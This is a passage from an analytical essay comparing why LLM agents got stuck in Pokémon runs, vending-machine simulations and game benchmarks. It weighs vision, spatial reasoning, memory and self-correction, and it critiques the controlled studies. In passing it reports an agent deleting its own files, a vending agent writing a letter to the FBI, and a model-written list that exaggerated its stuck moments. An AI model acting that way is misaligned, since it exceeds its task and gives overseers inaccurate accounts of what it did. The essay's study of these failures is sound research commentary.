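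Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reason before they act, scored slightly lower with memory in the game 2048. Gemini's score fell from 120.5 to 118.0 and Claude's from 114.2 to 107.1. The study also can't separate the effects of memory and self-correction, because the same module provided both the record and the prompt to reflect on it.

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of old memories and fresh information. In the study, an agent called EpicStar plays a strategy game against the built-in opponents, combining past episodes it retrieves with a working memory that holds information for the current task. Its performance fell when the researchers removed the step in which it explored options using working memory, so that it reasoned only from retrieved episodes. It also fell when they kept both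 memories but removed the mechanism that let each influence the other. An agent that relies on its record without considering the present situation resembles Claude at Mt. Moon, although these matches are far shorter than a Pokémon run. The researchers did not test a version without the store of past episodes, because they considered it too similar to an earlier agent they were already using for comparison.

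### What better vision fixed, and what it left

Victory Road is the best evidence for the visual explanation. Opus 4.7 could see the switches that had kept Opus 4.6 stuck there for months, and it finished the game. Karten and colleagues found that followers of these runs regularly named vision as the main cause of failure. One follower wrote that Claude "barely knows what up and down are". Zhang compared two generations of Gemini in Pokémon Crystal and found that errors in reading the screen remained a dominant problem even though the newer model reasoned better.

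Gemini's search for the TEA is evidence against poor vision as the cause, because Gemini could follow that false goal for hours without misreading anything on the screen. Removing pictures from Gemini's input made little difference to its play, and adding pictures to the text in *Orak* also made little difference.

An agent also has to reason about space, and the study of short games shows that some models do poorly at this even when they have the exact position of every object. Its perception module turned the game into a list of objects and positions, such as a box at (2,3). In Sokoban, the box-pushing game that Victory Road's puzzles resemble, the module raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 1.0 to 6.0 and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 1.3 to 5.3, while memory alone helped neither. With the same list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved only from 0.0 to 0.7, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama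 4 Maverick stayed at zero.

The models in the anonymous developer's tests had the same trouble with labelled grids, and Opus 4.7 still had it with one boulder in Victory Road. Karten and colleagues list the remaining difficulties as locating oneself, judging how many actions it takes to cover a distance, and recognising the objective. They compare what is missing to software that lets a robot build a map while tracking its own position on it.

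The same study's results are a reason to distrust any ranking of memory against vision, because the benefit of fixing one weakness depends on whether the harness already makes up for the other. In the matching game Candy Crush, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 126 without help, 187 with memory, 270 with perception and 484 with both. For o4-mini the figures were 111, 202, 32 and 487. With perception alone, o4-mini scored far below the 117 from random moves, but perception and memory together more than quadrupled its unaided score.

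The scores only partly support the paper's statement that memory has the more dramatic effect in this game. Perception alone helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than memory alone did, and memory alone lowered Gemini's score from 177 to 94. With three runs of each setup, even large differences could be partly luck. Claude's score with perception alone had a standard deviation of 240, nearly as large as the score itself.

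### Noticing, diagnosing and finding another option

The friend quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* blamed poor executive function (goals, prioritisation and attention), and thought most language models had a worse grasp of their goals than the average squirrel. In this view, Run 3's new notes system improved Claude's navigation, but no memory system can save an agent that wrongly decides it has reached its goal and deletes its files. The friend also noticed that Claude 3.7 could train its Pokémon or move forward, but not combine the two. It fought a little while the team was healthy, gave up on training after moderate injuries, and could not switch to a more modest plan when the team was too weak to go on.

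The vending agents are the best support for this diagnosis, because they had accurate text and the tools to check it. But in Pokémon, Claude Opus 4 could detect when it was stuck and still won no more badges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To get out of a stuck state, an agent has to notice that it is making no progress, find the belief responsible, and think of something else to try. The term "executive function" is too broad to be useful here because it covers all three. Claude 3.7 did not notice that it was making no progress during its deliberate blackouts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed within days that its business was in trouble, but it misidentified the cause. Opus 4 noticed that it was stuck but had no better idea. A reminder that it is stuck would help only Claude 3.7.

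The benchmark *Orak* tested a similar distinction by giving GPT-4o a module that reflected on its past moves, a module that planned, both, or neither. The researchers ranked the agents in each game, so a lower average is better, but the averages don't show how large the differences in performance were. GPT-4o averaged 3.4 with neither module, 3.1 with reflection, 3.3 with planning and 2.2 with both. Reflection alone helped little, as one would expect if noticing a mistake is useless without a new plan. A small Llama model did best with reflection alone, at 5.6, and worsened to 6.1 when the researchers added planning. They suspected that the longer instructions were too much for it.

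The source of a correction seems to matter more than how often the agent reflects. According to Google's description of its Pokémon harness, reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the critic saw the same context as the main model. Such a critic may notice repetition, but it shares the main model's false goals. In the other experiments, the corrections that worked best drew on something outside the agent's own record. At one of Andon Labs' vending machines, someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. In the Jev project, Claude Opus 5 read a log of decisions it had not made.

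Agents can also revise their own setup. In Karten and colleagues' Continual Harness, the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and rewrites its own instructions without restarting the game. The model began Pokémon Red and Emerald with no memories or hand-made tools and reached early to middle milestones. This is good evidence that a model can build much of its own support, but the worst stuck states of the Claude stream happened later in the game than these milestones.

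### What the vending-machine runs settle

A misread image could have started nearly any of the stuck states in Pokémon. Claude 3.7 might have dropped its belief about Mt. Moon at once if it had recognised the cave entrance by sight. The vending agents received only accurate text, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku still acted on false beliefs for hundreds of messages. So an agent can get badly stuck without any weakness in vision or spatial reasoning.

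Spirals like the letter to the FBI have become rare among newer models in Vending-Bench 2, and better vision can't be the reason because the task has no images. Some of the improvement on the Claude stream may therefore have had nothing to do with vision either. Opus 4.6 got through Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion far faster than Opus 4.5, although viewers describe the two models' vision as similar.

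The vending runs can't show how much vision mattered in Pokémon, but Victory Road suggests it mattered a great deal. The explanation that best fits both sets of cases is that weak vision and spatial reasoning determined where many of the Pokémon agents got stuck, while stored false beliefs kept most of the agents stuck for as long as they were. Memory contributed to both problems because it preserved the false beliefs and lost the facts that could have corrected them.

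### Limits of the evidence

The table contains only failures that lasted long enough to become known. It would not include an agent that wrote down a false statement and corrected it ten steps later, and the anonymous developer often saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reject its own earlier claims. Nobody has counted how many false beliefs agents form or how many of those lead to a stuck state, so the cases can show how a false belief keeps an agent stuck, but not how likely a typical false belief is to do so.

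Funny failures are also shared more widely than dull successes, and they become exaggerated in the retelling. After Claude's victory, a blogger published a list of Claude's stuck moments that Claude Opus 4.7 had written when asked for its favourites. According to the list, Claude spent four days trying to cut through the roof of Erika's Gym, but the viewer who followed that run described four days of circling the building, during which Claude also tried the roof.

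Most of the Pokémon rows are based on one run each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's times on one stretch of Pokémon Emerald varied threefold, so a difference of that size between two single runs can be luck. Larger differences, such as the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the Cinnabar Mansion, are less likely to be luck.

Viewers also had to infer what an agent believed from what it wrote. Written reasoning is much more informative than the result alone. When Karten's team displayed models' reasoning next to a live battle, they could see that a Qwen model was losing because it kept recalculating damage. The score would have shown only that it was playing badly. But written reasoning is not a complete record of what produced an action. When Opus 4.5 called the Card Key an irrelevant character, it may have misread the picture, followed its tendency to undervalue items, or both.

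Developers change the harness when an agent has been stuck for a long time. An agent that succeeds partly by chance may be about to escape anyway, so its escape can wrongly appear to result from the change. The evidence is better for Gemini's pathfinder, which could later solve the same floor of the Rocket Hideout in one attempt. No comparable test exists for Claude's critic at Mt. Moon.

Models have also read about Pokémon in detail, which shortened some stuck states and caused others. They know the story better than the puzzles. Agents may get stuck in dungeons partly because walkthroughs describe boulder puzzles with pictures or lists of moves that are hard to remember, so where agents get stuck may reflect their training text as well as their reasoning. Viewers saw later Claude models mention that the key in Silph Co. was on the fifth floor. If Opus 4.5 was one of those models, it knew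 where the key was but failed for weeks to use that knowledge.

Karten and colleagues argue that memorised text is not a serious problem for their battle scores. They reason that if models had seen a great deal of Pokémon material, small models would know the relevant facts too, and the gap between small and large models would be narrower. This isn't convincing, because larger models generally memorise more, which would also produce a wide gap. Their stronger argument is that knowing which type of Pokémon beats which does not by itself tell a model what to do over a hundred moves against an opponent whose team it can't fully see.

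It is also uncertain how far results from Pokémon apply elsewhere. The same researchers compared 16 models' battle scores with their results on 49 other benchmarks. The closest benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the battle scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order, and the average strength of the correlations was 0.45. These figures suggest that one can't simply infer a model's general ability from its Pokémon play, or the reverse, but they are too high to support the researchers' conclusion that Pokémon battles measure something nearly independent of ordinary tests.

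The controlled studies avoid some of these problems, but they use short games, mostly older models and few runs. Without a harness, the models in the study of short games did not, on average, differ from random play by more than chance would explain, and *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark, reports that 40% of such runs failed to beat random play. A test in which the unaided model plays at random can show that a harness matters, but it is a poor guide to what goes wrong in a model that plays well for weeks. The tables also contain at least one error. They list GPT-4o's Tetris score with both modules as 106.7, which repeats its score in 2048 and contradicts the 14.0 given elsewhere in the same paper. None of these studies lasted long enough for an agent to write a false note, forget where it came from and act on it for days.
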